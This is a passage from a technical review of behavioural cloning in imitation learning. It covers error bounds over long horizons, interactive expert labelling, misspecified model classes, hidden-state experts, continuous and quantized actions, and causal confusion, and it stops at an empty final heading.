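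If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the clone has to learn probabilities instead of single actions, which can take much longer. Telling a 50% habit from a 51% habit takes on the order of 10,000 observations. The bound of Foster and colleagues for this case has two terms. Up to constants, they are:

√(σ²·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R·log(n)·log(|Π|/δ)/n

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected return. It is the sum, over the steps of an episode, of the average squared difference between the value of the chosen action and the average value of the expert's actions in that situation. If σ is zero, only the second term is left, and the gap falls roughly as 1/n. Otherwise the first term dominates as n grows, and halving the gap takes four times the data instead of twice.

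In the worst case, σ is as large as R. If each step is worth up to one point, the number of demonstrations needed to get within a fixed number of points of the expert is then proportional to H², even with parameter sharing. No method can avoid this in general, because there is a matching lower bound. If no single action changes the expected return by much, the number needed is proportional only to H.

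An optimal expert randomises only between equally good actions, so its σ is zero. The slow rate thus applies to experts that sometimes choose a worse action by chance. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) places the same condition on the result.

Rajaraman and colleagues, in contrast, prove a rate of S·H²·log(n)/n even for experts that randomise, but this rate is an average over possible datasets. A clone that copies the observed frequencies will overuse a good action in some datasets and a bad one in others, and these errors largely cancel. Anyone training a clone has only one dataset, and Foster and colleagues prove that the clone's performance can then easily be off by an amount of order 1/√n. They consider the faster average rate peculiar to small tabular problems.

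### Does asking the expert reduce the shortage?

Foster and colleagues find that, for deterministic experts and with no further assumptions about the model class, no interactive method can beat the rate of behavioural cloning. This is surprising given DAgger's better bound. Their proof uses another example involving a rare situation.

An episode starts in state y with probability 1/(56n) and otherwise in state x, and it stays in the same state throughout. The two possible experts act alike in x and differently in y, and points can be earned only in y. After n episodes the learner has most likely never seen y, so it can't tell which expert it is copying, and it can't steer into y to find out. When y does come up, a wrong guess can lose all H points, so the expected gap is at least a constant times H/n. This holds even though each mistake loses only one point and is easy to correct, which are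 the conditions that favour DAgger. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a similar proof with many start states, each with one fact that the learner can discover only if that state comes up in training.

The result counts whole episodes, but Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, object that experts may charge for each label. Their method runs the current policy and asks the expert to label one randomly chosen situation from each rollout. The same number of labels then covers many more episodes, and so more of the rare cases. For a deterministic expert in the model class, the gap is at most about μH·log|Π| divided by the number of labels, where μ is the recoverability measure. For the same number of recorded decisions, cloning has the same bound with μ replaced by R. If an interactive label costs C times as much as a recorded one, asking the expert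 gives the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ.

Li and Zhang also tested this on four simulated control tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps. Their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though the benefit was smaller on the easier ones. The comparison does not include the effort of running the extra rollouts, which is small in a simulator but may not be on a robot.

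Interaction can also help when the expert is hard to copy but its corrections are simple. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a very complicated random pattern and the second move can repair any mistake. DAgger only has to learn the repair, instead of the pattern that behavioural cloning has to learn.

### Experiments with longer episodes

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues varied the length of the same tasks from 50 to 500 decisions. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure earns points for walking, and in the Atari game BeamRider, the player earns points for destroying enemies. Both experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning that always took their top-ranked action. Each clone started from new random weights but had the expert's architecture, so the model class was certain to contain the expert. The researchers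 rescaled scores so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every length.

For a given number of demonstrations, the rescaled gap on Walker2d was about the same at every episode length. On BeamRider it shrank slightly as episodes got longer, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from.

In two other tasks, the gap did grow with the horizon. It grew slightly in a simple driving game, where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, and clearly in a text task, where a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order. The detailed text results don't support the paper's introduction, which describes performance on text as largely independent of the horizon.

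Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the complexity of the expert's policy. Closing a longer string is harder, so the clone has a more complicated policy to learn. They measured complexity roughly, by the size of the expert's weights, which rose with length in the bracket task but much less in the driving game. This fits the theory, in which log|Π| may grow with H, but a single rough measure is weak evidence that complexity caused the increase.

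The experiments also give little evidence of a benefit from log loss, because squared error worked about as well on Walker2d and in the driving game. The median AutoAscend game lasts more than 50 times as long as the longest episode in these experiments. Foster and colleagues chose Walker2d and BeamRider because they don't become harder as an episode goes on, whereas NetHack does, since longer games reach deeper levels with new monsters and items.

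### What has to be true

The most important assumption is realisability, which means that Π contains the expert's policy. It made the counting argument work, because the expert's policy always fits the data and more demonstrations rule out other policies. If Π doesn't contain the expert's policy, there may be no good policy left to find. The clones on Walker2d and BeamRider satisfied realisability by design. But a network that reads NetHack's screen may not be able to reproduce AutoAscend, a large hand-written program with its own memory.

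The theorem also doesn't cover deterministic experts with continuous actions, such as steering angles, so it excludes much of robotics. A clone will almost never output exactly the expert's number, so it disagrees with the expert in practically every episode and ρ is close to 1. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* notes that log loss can't provide the guarantee in that case.

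Where the conditions hold, the gap should keep shrinking towards zero as demonstrations accumulate, even if a long tail slows progress. A gap that levels off well above zero suggests that something else is wrong. Something else must have been wrong with Park and Levine's failed robot clones, which had an unlimited supply of demonstrations. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend checking a failed clone's data coverage as well as how much history it receives, how it was trained and how far its rollouts stray from the data.

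## When does more data leave a gap?

More demonstrations can't bring a clone up to the expert's level if its network is too simple to represent the expert's policy, or if the expert acted on information that the clone doesn't receive. Both are forms of misspecification. A gap can also remain when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, because the clone's output always differs slightly from the expert's, and in some systems the difference grows at every step.

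### A model class without the expert

If the model class Π doesn't contain the expert, training with log loss can select a policy that is worse than the best policy in Π by a factor that grows with the horizon. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

They compare policies by the squared Hellinger distance, D². To calculate it, take the square root of each trajectory's probability under the two policies, square the difference, and add up the results over all trajectories. D² is 0 if the policies produce the same trajectories equally often, and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. With a deterministic expert, the gap in return is at most 4R·D², where R is the most an episode can pay. The guarantee they want has this form:

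D²(clone, expert) ≤ C · D²(best policy in Π, expert) + a term that shrinks to zero as n grows

If Π contains the expert, the first term on the right is zero and only the term that shrinks as n grows is left, as in the bound of Foster and colleagues. Otherwise the first term remains, however large n becomes. The approximation factor C limits how much worse the clone can be than the best policy in Π.

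For log loss and a fixed chance of failure, C is at most of order H·log W, where W is the largest ratio between the probability that the expert gives an action and the probability that a policy in Π gives it. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that C can be this large even with unlimited data.

Their example has only two policies to choose from. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 decisions, each between actions *a* and *b*. A red light comes on at the start of one episode in 10,000, and a blue light at the start of 23% of episodes. The expert always chooses *b* after a red light and *a* otherwise. Policy A copies the expert perfectly unless the light is red, in which case it chooses the right action with probability 0.1 at every step. Policy B copies the expert perfectly except at the first decision after a blue light, where it chooses the right action with probability 0.8.

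| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with at least one mistake | 0.01% | 4.6% |
| Average log loss per episode | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Log loss selects B, although B makes a mistake in 460 times as many episodes. This is because A is badly wrong at all 1,000 decisions after a red light, and log loss counts each one. More data doesn't change the choice, because these figures are long-run averages. Longer episodes make the problem worse, because ten times as many decisions would raise A's loss tenfold, but A would still fail in only 0.01% of episodes. If A gave b a probability of zero after a red light, a single red-light episode in the data would make A's loss infinite.

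Whether B is the worse choice depends on how mistakes affect the reward. If the first mistake ruins an episode, B's gap is 460 times as large as A's. If each mistake deducts one point, B loses an average of 0.05 points per episode and A loses 0.09, so selecting by log loss gave the right choice. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too pessimistic when the rewards have a known structure.

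### Can a different objective avoid the factor of H?

Two changes to log loss make it more reliable. The first mixes some of the expert's own probabilities into the clone's during training, which prevents infinite losses but requires an expert that can report its probabilities, as a trained network can. The second trains several clones on separate parts of the data, then chooses between them with a more robust test. Even with both changes, C is roughly proportional to H.

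Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do better in every task. The result covers any objective that sums a separate loss for each decision, and even some interactive methods. But it concerns a ratio, which can be large even when the loss is tiny. In the task used in the proof, the policies have a separate rule for each step, and the best of them has a D² of only 2^(−H). For 100 decisions, even 100 times that amount is practically zero. The theorem therefore rules out a better general guarantee without showing that real clones lose much.

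A constant C is possible in principle with the ρ-estimator, a statistical method. It compares policies in pairs by the probability they give to whole trajectories, and it limits how much any one trajectory can count. In the example, red-light episodes would count against A by about 0.0001 on average and blue-light episodes against B by about 0.013, so the method would select A.

The ρ-estimator takes too much computation to be practical for a large network, because it has to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival in Π. Faster methods are unlikely to match it, since under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant C in general, even for simple linear models. The proof leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve an intermediate C, such as √H. When there are only two actions, learning blocks of K decisions together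 reduces C to about H/K, but the computation grows very quickly with K.

A larger model is the most direct remedy for this kind of misspecification. It can bring the best policy in Π closer to the expert, and any such improvement also shrinks the term that C multiplies. It may need more demonstrations, because a larger class contains more policies to rule out. A longer memory helps if the policies in Π fall short because they ignore the past. More data for the same small model removes only the part of the gap caused by too little data.

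### An expert that knew more than the clone

No network, however large, can reproduce decisions that depend on facts missing from its input. Researchers often create this situation on purpose. They train an expert on a simulator's exact state, including every joint angle and velocity, because that is much easier than learning from camera images. Then they train a clone to copy the expert from images alone. Zhou and colleagues' programs had a similar advantage in their browser games.

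*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies when such an expert is worth copying. It uses a measure called decodability error, which is one minus the probability of the most likely true state given the clone's history at each step, averaged over the histories that a policy produces. If the clone can be 90% sure of the state on average, the error is 0.1.

Suppose the clone draws a state at random from these probabilities and does what the expert would do there. If the total reward in an episode is at most one, the clone's gap is at most twice the sum of the decodability errors over all steps. The gap can therefore stay small on a long task if the errors fade over the episode, but if they don't, the bound grows too large to be useful.

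Whether they fade depends on how random the environment is. Song and colleagues analyse a sensor that identifies the true state with probability 1 − δ and may otherwise mislead. In a deterministic environment, the only unknown is the starting state, and each reading adds evidence about it. If δ is small, the decodability error falls exponentially, and the total gap is of order δ for any horizon.

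A clone that remembers only the last L readings does slightly worse. If there are S possible states, it may lose up to 2H√S·(8δ)^(L/2) more. With δ = 0.01, every two extra readings make this term 12.5 times smaller. The guarantee is for an interactive method with unlimited data. Behavioural cloning may learn a different policy, because its input includes the expert's past actions and the clone can come to rely on them.

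Random environments are harder. In the extreme case, the environment jumps to a random state at every step, so earlier readings give no information about the current state and the clone can use only the latest one. If δ is 0.01, the clone gets at least one misleading reading in 63% of 100-step episodes. If the expert acts differently in every state, the mismatch with the expert's trajectories is of order δH until it reaches its maximum, and neither a longer memory nor more data can reduce this mismatch.

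Song and colleagues accept that such complete randomness is unrealistic, but any randomness makes old observations less informative. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, has an advantage here because it searches for the best policy given what the agent can see. Copying an expert that sees everything doesn't always produce that policy. For example, such an expert never needs to look around, so its demonstrations can't teach a clone to gather information.

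### Tests on a walker, a dog and a humanoid

The experiments used three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that had to run, and a dog and a humanoid that had to walk. The experts received the simulator's state, while the clones normally received the last three camera images. Behavioural cloning used 2,000 expert episodes.

Song and colleagues tested how much the images reveal by training separate networks to predict the state from up to five images. The errors were largest at the start of an episode and didn't disappear later. Joint angles were much easier to predict than angular velocities. On a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1, the squared error was 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow and 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle. Some of this error may come from the networks, since a better one might extract more from the same images.

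Without added randomness, behavioural cloning was competitive on the walker but fell short on the dog and the humanoid. DAgger did best on all three with the same kind of input, so missing information can't explain the whole shortfall. More likely, the missing information caused errors that the clone could not avoid and had not learned to recover from.

Song and colleagues then varied the episode length from 50 to 450 steps. They rescaled the rewards so that the maximum total per episode was one point at any length, and divided the gap by the clone's average prediction error. The gap still grew strongly with episode length for behavioural cloning, and less for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little or no such growth on Walker2d, where the clone had the expert's inputs and architecture. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding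 errors than a shortage of demonstrations. That is plausible, but the two sets of experiments also used different bodies, inputs and experts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Noise added to every motor command made the environment random. Policies trained with DAgger and with reinforcement learning took the last two, three or four images as input. The extra images didn't improve the DAgger policies but sometimes improved the reinforcement learning ones, whose advantage over DAgger generally grew with the noise. This agrees with the theory, although testing only two to four images can't establish the effect of a much longer memory.

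### Some experts are easier to copy

Uncertainty about the state does no harm if the expert would take the same action in every state consistent with the clone's history. Song and colleagues therefore define a second measure, action-prediction error, which is one minus the probability of the expert's most likely action given that history. For a deterministic expert, this error is never larger than the decodability error and can replace it in the bound on the gap.

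This suggests changing the expert. Song and colleagues trained experts under five levels of motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5, and used DAgger to copy each one in an environment with noise of 0.2. Clones of some experts trained with more noise scored higher than clones of the expert trained at 0.2, even though that expert had trained in the same environment. The difference was large on the humanoid and small on the dog. The higher-scoring clones also had lower prediction errors.

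A likely reason is that an expert whose actions are noisy avoids those that only just work. Suppose any steering angle between 10 and 30 degrees gets a car round a bend. An expert with perfect control can use any of these angles and may choose very different ones in similar situations. If the expert's steering is off by up to 8 degrees at random, it has to aim between 18 and 22 degrees. A clone that can't tell two similar bends apart will then be nearly right in both.

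The benefit disappeared when the environment had no motor noise. Song and colleagues tested for it only with DAgger and call their work a proof of concept, so the benefit may not carry over to ordinary cloning.

When the clone lacks information that the expert uses, a longer memory can help if the clone's history contains that information and the model is large enough to use it. NetHack is a good place to test this because AutoAscend has its own memory. If the history doesn't contain the information, more demonstrations only improve the clone's estimate of how likely the expert is to take each action. The remaining options are to give the clone better inputs or to choose an expert that depends less on the hidden facts.

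### Continuous actions and two systems that look the same

When actions are continuous, it is more useful to measure how far the clone's action is from the expert's than to check whether the two match exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that sees n exact samples of a smooth function. The learner can predict new values to within about 1/n, but its chance of getting a new value exactly right can still be zero.

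Small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but require opposite corrections.

Each system has a state with two coordinates, p and q, and the aim is to keep p at zero. Near the origin, the expert's demonstrations only ever show p = 0, so they don't reveal how the expert would respond if p drifted. Because the clone's policy is smooth, its response to a small p is roughly a·p, for some number a that the data don't determine. With one choice of the paper's constants, p changes as follows at each step:

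- In system 1, the new p is (1.5 + a) times the old p.
- In system 2, the new p is (−0.875 + a) times the old p.

For p to shrink, the multiplier must be between −1 and 1. This requires an a between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2, so no value of a works in both. With the best compromise, an a of about −0.31, p grows by a factor of 1.19 per step in either system, and an initial error of 0.0001 reaches about 0.5 after 50 steps.

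Both systems are still stable if the controller does nothing. System 1 is stable because q pushes back against p. But the expert's actions cancel the effect of q on p, and a clone that matches the demonstrations must also cancel this stabilising effect. An imperfect clone can therefore destabilise a system that would have been stable without it.

The initial error comes from other episodes, which start in a region where the expert's first action follows a complicated function. The clone can't learn this function exactly from finitely many demonstrations, so its first action pushes p slightly away from zero.

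### How much data would it take?

Write ε_n for the error that the best learner can achieve on the expert's own situations with n demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some stable systems the clone's expected cost, up to constants, is at least:

min(1.05^H · ε_n, a limit that depends on how sharply the policy can bend)

The result holds for any method that learns only from the demonstrations, even if it is also given the cost function, as long as it returns a "simple policy". A simple policy has no memory, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. Ordinary regression with a smooth network produces such a policy.

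More data eventually helps, because ε_n falls as n grows. But the multiplier 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 39 billion for 500. If doubling the data halves ε_n, the number of demonstrations needed for a given cost doubles with roughly every 14 steps added to the task, so a task 140 steps longer needs over 900 times as many. The multiplier was at most H² in the bounds for discrete actions and a clean expert.

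With discrete actions, the data needed can also grow exponentially if the expert's recorded actions are noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* proves this for offline cloning when the noise rate is well above 1/H, even if the expert is otherwise deterministic.

Unlike ordinary cloning, the setting of *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) requires the clone to match the expert without the expert's noise. More data can leave a gap in this setting, most clearly in a task where one wrong action can't be undone. If noise corrupts 5% of actions, only 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no corrupted action, so few recordings show how the expert would act without noise in the later steps.

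If the continuous system is unstable by itself, the proof no longer needs to restrict the clone to simple policies. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the cost can then grow as 2^H·ε_n, up to a constant, for every policy, including random ones and ones with memory. The expert keeps these systems under control, but its recordings don't show how. The proof does need a state with many coordinates, at least 43 for a 100-step task.

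### Better data and more flexible policies

The clone fails in the two-system example because the demonstrations never show how the expert responds when p isn't zero. Demonstrations with small deviations in every direction would supply the missing number a. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out and the expert stabilises the system, ordinary behavioural cloning avoids the exponential growth. The clone's shortfall is then at most proportional to H times the training error, plus a small term for states near the edge of the data.

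One way to get such data is to disturb the system slightly while the expert acts. The recorded action must be the one the expert intended, or the labels become noisy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses this method. Pomerleau's shifted road images served the same purpose.

Policies that aren't simple can also avoid the gap in some systems. Suppose p doubles at each step and an unknown sign determines whether it also flips. A policy with memory can work out the sign from the result of one action, then bring p to zero. A policy without memory can guess the sign at random, with a 50% chance of success at each step, but p keeps growing until it guesses correctly. A larger network or a longer memory makes these strategies possible, but the policy doesn't learn them because the demonstrations contain no such experiments.

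Simchowitz and colleagues also trained clones on a stable system of the difficult kind. During ordinary regression training, the held-out loss fell while performance in rollouts got worse. Diffusion policies, which build an action from random noise and can represent complicated distributions, did better, and committing to blocks of actions helped further. But over long rollouts, doing nothing beat every learned policy. The system was built to be hard for clones, so these results confirm the theory but don't show how often real robots face the same problem.

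### Does rounding the actions help?

Many robot models avoid continuous outputs by dividing the range of each action into bins and predicting a bin. Log loss then works again, because the clone can match the expert's bin exactly. But binning introduces a rounding error, ε_q, that doesn't shrink with more data.

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* shows how the two errors add up. For an expert that acts at random, with up to one point per step, the gap is at most about:

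H·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H²·ε_q

The first term goes to zero as n grows, but the second remains, so the bound can't fall below it. With 100 steps and a rounding error of 0.001, the second term is about 10 points out of 100, ignoring constants. Narrower bins reduce it, but they also give the clone more actions to tell apart, which can increase the number of demonstrations it needs.

The bound requires a stable system and a policy whose action probabilities change gradually with the state. This differs from the smoothness in the two-system example, where the action itself changed gradually. If the probabilities change gradually, a clone slightly off course will most likely choose the same action it would have chosen on course. Its small deviations then don't feed back into its decisions and grow, as they did before. A deterministic policy can't meet this condition exactly, but with bins it can meet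 a weaker version that ignores small differences between actions.

The choice of bins also matters. Some systems learn a set of representative actions from the data instead of dividing the range evenly. With a learned set, the clone can lose a fixed share of all the points even when the average rounding error on the expert's data is tiny, demonstrations are unlimited, and the system is stable. This is because two nearly equal actions may round to very different ones, so a clone slightly off course can suddenly do something else. Evenly spaced bins limit the size of such jumps.

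Learning a model of the environment as well can reduce the floor from H²·ε_q to about H·ε_q. The clone plans its whole sequence of actions inside the model, where it stays close to the expert's situations, and then carries out the sequence without looking at the real state. This only works if the system is stable and the model is accurate, and learning such a model for a long task may be harder than cloning the expert. A matching lower bound shows that methods which learn each step from the data up to that step can't in general get below order H·ε_q. With a fixed set of bins, some of the gap therefore remains however many demonstrations the expert provides.

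## Do clones learn the wrong cues, and does scale correct them?

A clone can't copy decisions that depend on information it lacks, but giving it more information can also make it worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the network with the covered dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only if the light is already on.

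The brake light is an effect of braking, but it also predicts braking, because a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. Relying on the light, a typical case of causal confusion, does little harm on held-out recordings, where the driver controls it. In a rollout, however, the light stays off until the clone itself brakes, so the clone gets no cue to start braking.

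A misleading cue can be as informative as the real causes. In MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gives about the expert's next action. The two real causes gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the previous action, which is the misleading cue, gave 0.65. A standard statistical test for causes also failed to tell them apart. It checks whether an input still improves the prediction once the previous situation and action are known. In MountainCar those two already determine the current situation, so all three inputs looked almost irrelevant, at under 0.03 bits each.

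### Adding one misleading input

To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of clones with the same network design and demonstrations, but also gave one clone in each pair the expert's previous action. They used MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, where the input is a list of numbers, they added the previous action to one clone's list and random noise to the other's. In the Atari games, one clone saw the previous action as a small digit on the screen, while the other saw the normal screen.

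All the clones reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the clones without the extra cue scored closer to the expert. The clones with the cue either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or never did so within the range tested. In Pong, the clone with the cue had a lower held-out loss than the clone without it, but a worse score.

A further experiment confirmed that the cue was responsible. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could use any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in rollouts, and kept those that scored well. In MountainCar and Hopper, this search selected the real causes, excluded the previous action, and recovered most of the lost score within tens of episodes.

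These experiments added the cue on purpose, but the same pattern appears with an ordinary input in a 2019 driving study by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce. Wang and colleagues trained clones to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V, with or without a record of where the car had recently been.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
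| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity is normally the exponential of the log loss and can't fall below 1, so the first row probably shows the log loss itself. Either way, the clone with the history predicted the demonstrations better than the clone without it, but drove about half as far.

### Copying the previous action

A clone can make this mistake without a brake light or even the previous action among its inputs, because it can often work out what the expert just did by comparing the last two images. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the clone can easily recover past actions from its observations.

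Their example is a car that waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. Suppose the recording contains 100 decisions, "brake" before the change and "drive" after it. A clone that repeats the previous action is right on all but one. If it gives repetition a probability of 0.99, its average log loss is only 0.056, so learning to watch the traffic light can lower the loss by at most 0.056. But if the clone always takes its most probable action, it never sets off. If it samples its actions, it sets off after about 100 decisions on average, whatever colour the light is.

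Wen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in six simulated robot tasks. The clones saw only joint positions, not velocities or forces, but received the last two observations so that they could estimate velocities. The researchers then trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The clones were more predictable than the experts in all six tasks. The prediction error was 3.3 times smaller for the clone than for the expert in HalfCheetah, and 38 times smaller in Humanoid. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's score. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

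Even so, the second observation usually helped, because it also contained information the clone needed:

| Task | Clone, one observation | Clone, two observations | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 2,428 |

To find out how much copying the previous action hurt the clones' performance, Wen and colleagues trained the network to discard information about that action, except for what it shares with the next one. In Hopper, one version of this method raised the average score from 293 to 683, although its prediction error on held-out data was about ten times higher. The full method reached 1,086, still well short of the expert's 1,780, so copying was probably not the only problem. Wen and colleagues also report that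 the method did not yet significantly improve clones that worked from images.

### Causal confusion or feedback?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that clones rely on such cues but dispute the causal explanation. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous situation and action as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together without either causing the other. Spencer and colleagues object that the clone can observe every relevant variable in these experiments, so the recordings show the same relation between situation and action that an experimenter would find by setting up each situation and watching the expert. If the recordings also cover every relevant situation and the model class contains the expert's policy, cloning must converge on that policy as data accumulate.

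On this view, clones fail because they have too little data or an inadequate model. The remaining error is concentrated where the cue is misleading, and feedback makes it worse. Once the clone brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, so it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues regard this as a conspicuous case of distribution shift.

In support, Spencer and colleagues trained clones on 25 expert episodes, with and without the previous action as an input. On MountainCar, the clone scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, while the expert averaged −99.6. On the walking task Walker2d, the clone scored 5,349 without it and 4,451 with it, while the expert scored 5,496. The 4,451 score had a spread of 1,491, so the difference between the clones could be due to chance. Spencer and colleagues also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done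 badly, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different model classes. This suggests that the damage from a misleading cue depends heavily on how the clone is trained.

Both sides agree that a hidden common cause would do lasting harm. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver who sees from the tail light of the car in front that it is slowing down. If the clone's input omits the tail light, cloning is not guaranteed to match the driver. This is the missing-information problem again, which differs from the case where the clone can see a brake light but misinterprets it.

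Showing that a clone relies on the wrong input is therefore not enough, because both explanations predict it. Lee clearly showed such reliance in the drone clone that completed none of its 60 missions. Replacing the drone's last command with one from another moment changed the clone's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. In the expert's flights, the last command was within about 0.02 metres per second of the next one, so copying alone would explain the clone's excellent held-out accuracy.

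Two other experiments could help tell the two explanations apart. One is to recreate recorded observations and ask the expert to act on each. If the expert's choices differ from those in the recordings, something hidden influenced the original choices, and there is true confounding. The other is to keep adding data for a clone that has all of the expert's inputs and a model class that contains the expert, using demonstrations in which the cue and the real cause often disagree. If Spencer and colleagues are right, the clone with the cue will catch up. De Haan and colleagues' curves come close to this second experiment, but they cover a limited range of dataset sizes, and nothing ensured that the demonstrations included enough disagreements.

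If the recordings never show the brake light on when the road is clear, the rules "brake if there is an obstacle" and "brake if there is an obstacle or the light is on" fit them equally well, and more recordings of the same kind can't help the model choose between them. If such moments occur but are rare, a larger dataset will include more of them, and a larger model may make better use of them.

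### A toy braking task

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of scale. It starts with a toy version of the brake-light problem. The network receives two yes-or-no inputs, whether there is an obstacle and whether the car braked on the previous step, plus three inputs of random noise. The correct rule is to brake whenever there is an obstacle. Obstacles last for several steps, so when the expert brakes, the car has usually braked on the previous step too.

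Yue and colleagues measured what a network had learned by comparing the two situations in which the inputs disagree:

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that brakes with probability 0.99 in the first situation and 0.01 in the second has a c of 4.6. If it follows the light instead, c is −4.6, and if it brakes with the same probability in both situations, c is 0. A perfect policy never brakes in the second situation, so its c is infinite.

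Every network with at least one nonlinear layer eventually learned something close to the correct rule, and deeper networks learned it faster. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule solves the task. This is surprising because a linear model trained with log loss has no poor local minima. The failure may be an artefact of the training set-up.

The toy task favours scaling because the expert's behaviour supplies both informative situations. An obstacle appears one step before the light comes on, and the light stays on for one step after the obstacle has gone. The data are therefore enough to determine the correct rule, and the network only has to learn it. This agrees with Spencer and colleagues' explanation.

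### Scaling up to real games

Yue and colleagues then trained transformers with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on more than 8,300 hours of human play, about 600 million pairs of images and actions from over 40 games. The models see the screen 20 times a second and control the keyboard and mouse. They also receive the player's previous actions, which they can learn to copy. The team kept this input because it made the models play more like people, holding a direction for a while before changing it. Models trained with little data and a simpler output stage showed pronounced causal confusion.

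For the scaling experiments, they used about 500 million frames and trained each model on 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of them. They fitted the lowest test loss with:

L(D) = L∞ + (D_c/D)^α

D is the number of training frames, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. For the largest model, L∞ = 1.111, D_c = 17 and α = 0.2336. The loss is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, which would be 1 if the model predicted every key with certainty. People aren't perfectly predictable, so it isn't surprising that L∞ is slightly above 1.

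With this exponent, doubling the data reduces the part of the loss above the floor by 15%, and halving that part takes about 19 times as much data. By the formula, the loss falls from about 1.146 at 30 million frames to 1.129 at 500 million. The change is tiny because the loss was already near its floor, which may be because players hold most keys for many frames. The fit is also uncertain, since it estimates three constants from only five dataset sizes.

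Such a small change in average loss reveals little about which inputs the model uses, so Yue and colleagues computed a separate causality score:

1. Take a recorded sequence of frames and actions.
2. Replace each frame, with probability 0.5, by a frame from a different scene in the same game. Leave the actions unchanged.
3. Divide the sequence into 10 equal parts and, at the end of each, compare the model's predictions for the original and altered versions. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
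4. Add up the results over the 10 parts and a batch of 32 sequences.

A model that only copied previous actions would score zero, because those actions stay the same. The score rose with both model size and dataset size, except with the smallest dataset of 30 million frames, where larger models didn't reliably score higher. It also rose during training, even after the model had begun to overfit. At some stages of training, the 600-million-parameter model scored higher with 30 million frames than with 500 million. Yue and colleagues therefore compared each model at the point where its test loss was lowest.

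The real models don't clearly confirm the toy task's finding about depth. The 600-million-parameter model has 9 layers and the 300-million-parameter one has 20, yet the larger, shallower model generally did better in play:

| Parameters | Layers | Hovercraft lap, seconds | Shooter, hits made minus hits taken | Faults per 100 seconds, Doom and Quake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 | 6.7 |
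| 300 million | 20 | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 600 million | 9 | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 | 4.2 |

The first two tests are simple games that Yue and colleagues built, with 16 runs per model. For the last column, people who didn't know which model was playing counted faults such as hitting walls, missing targets and standing idle. Its figures average the published scores for 18 runs. The largest model made over a third fewer faults than the smallest, but the shooter scores barely differ.

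### What the causality score leaves open

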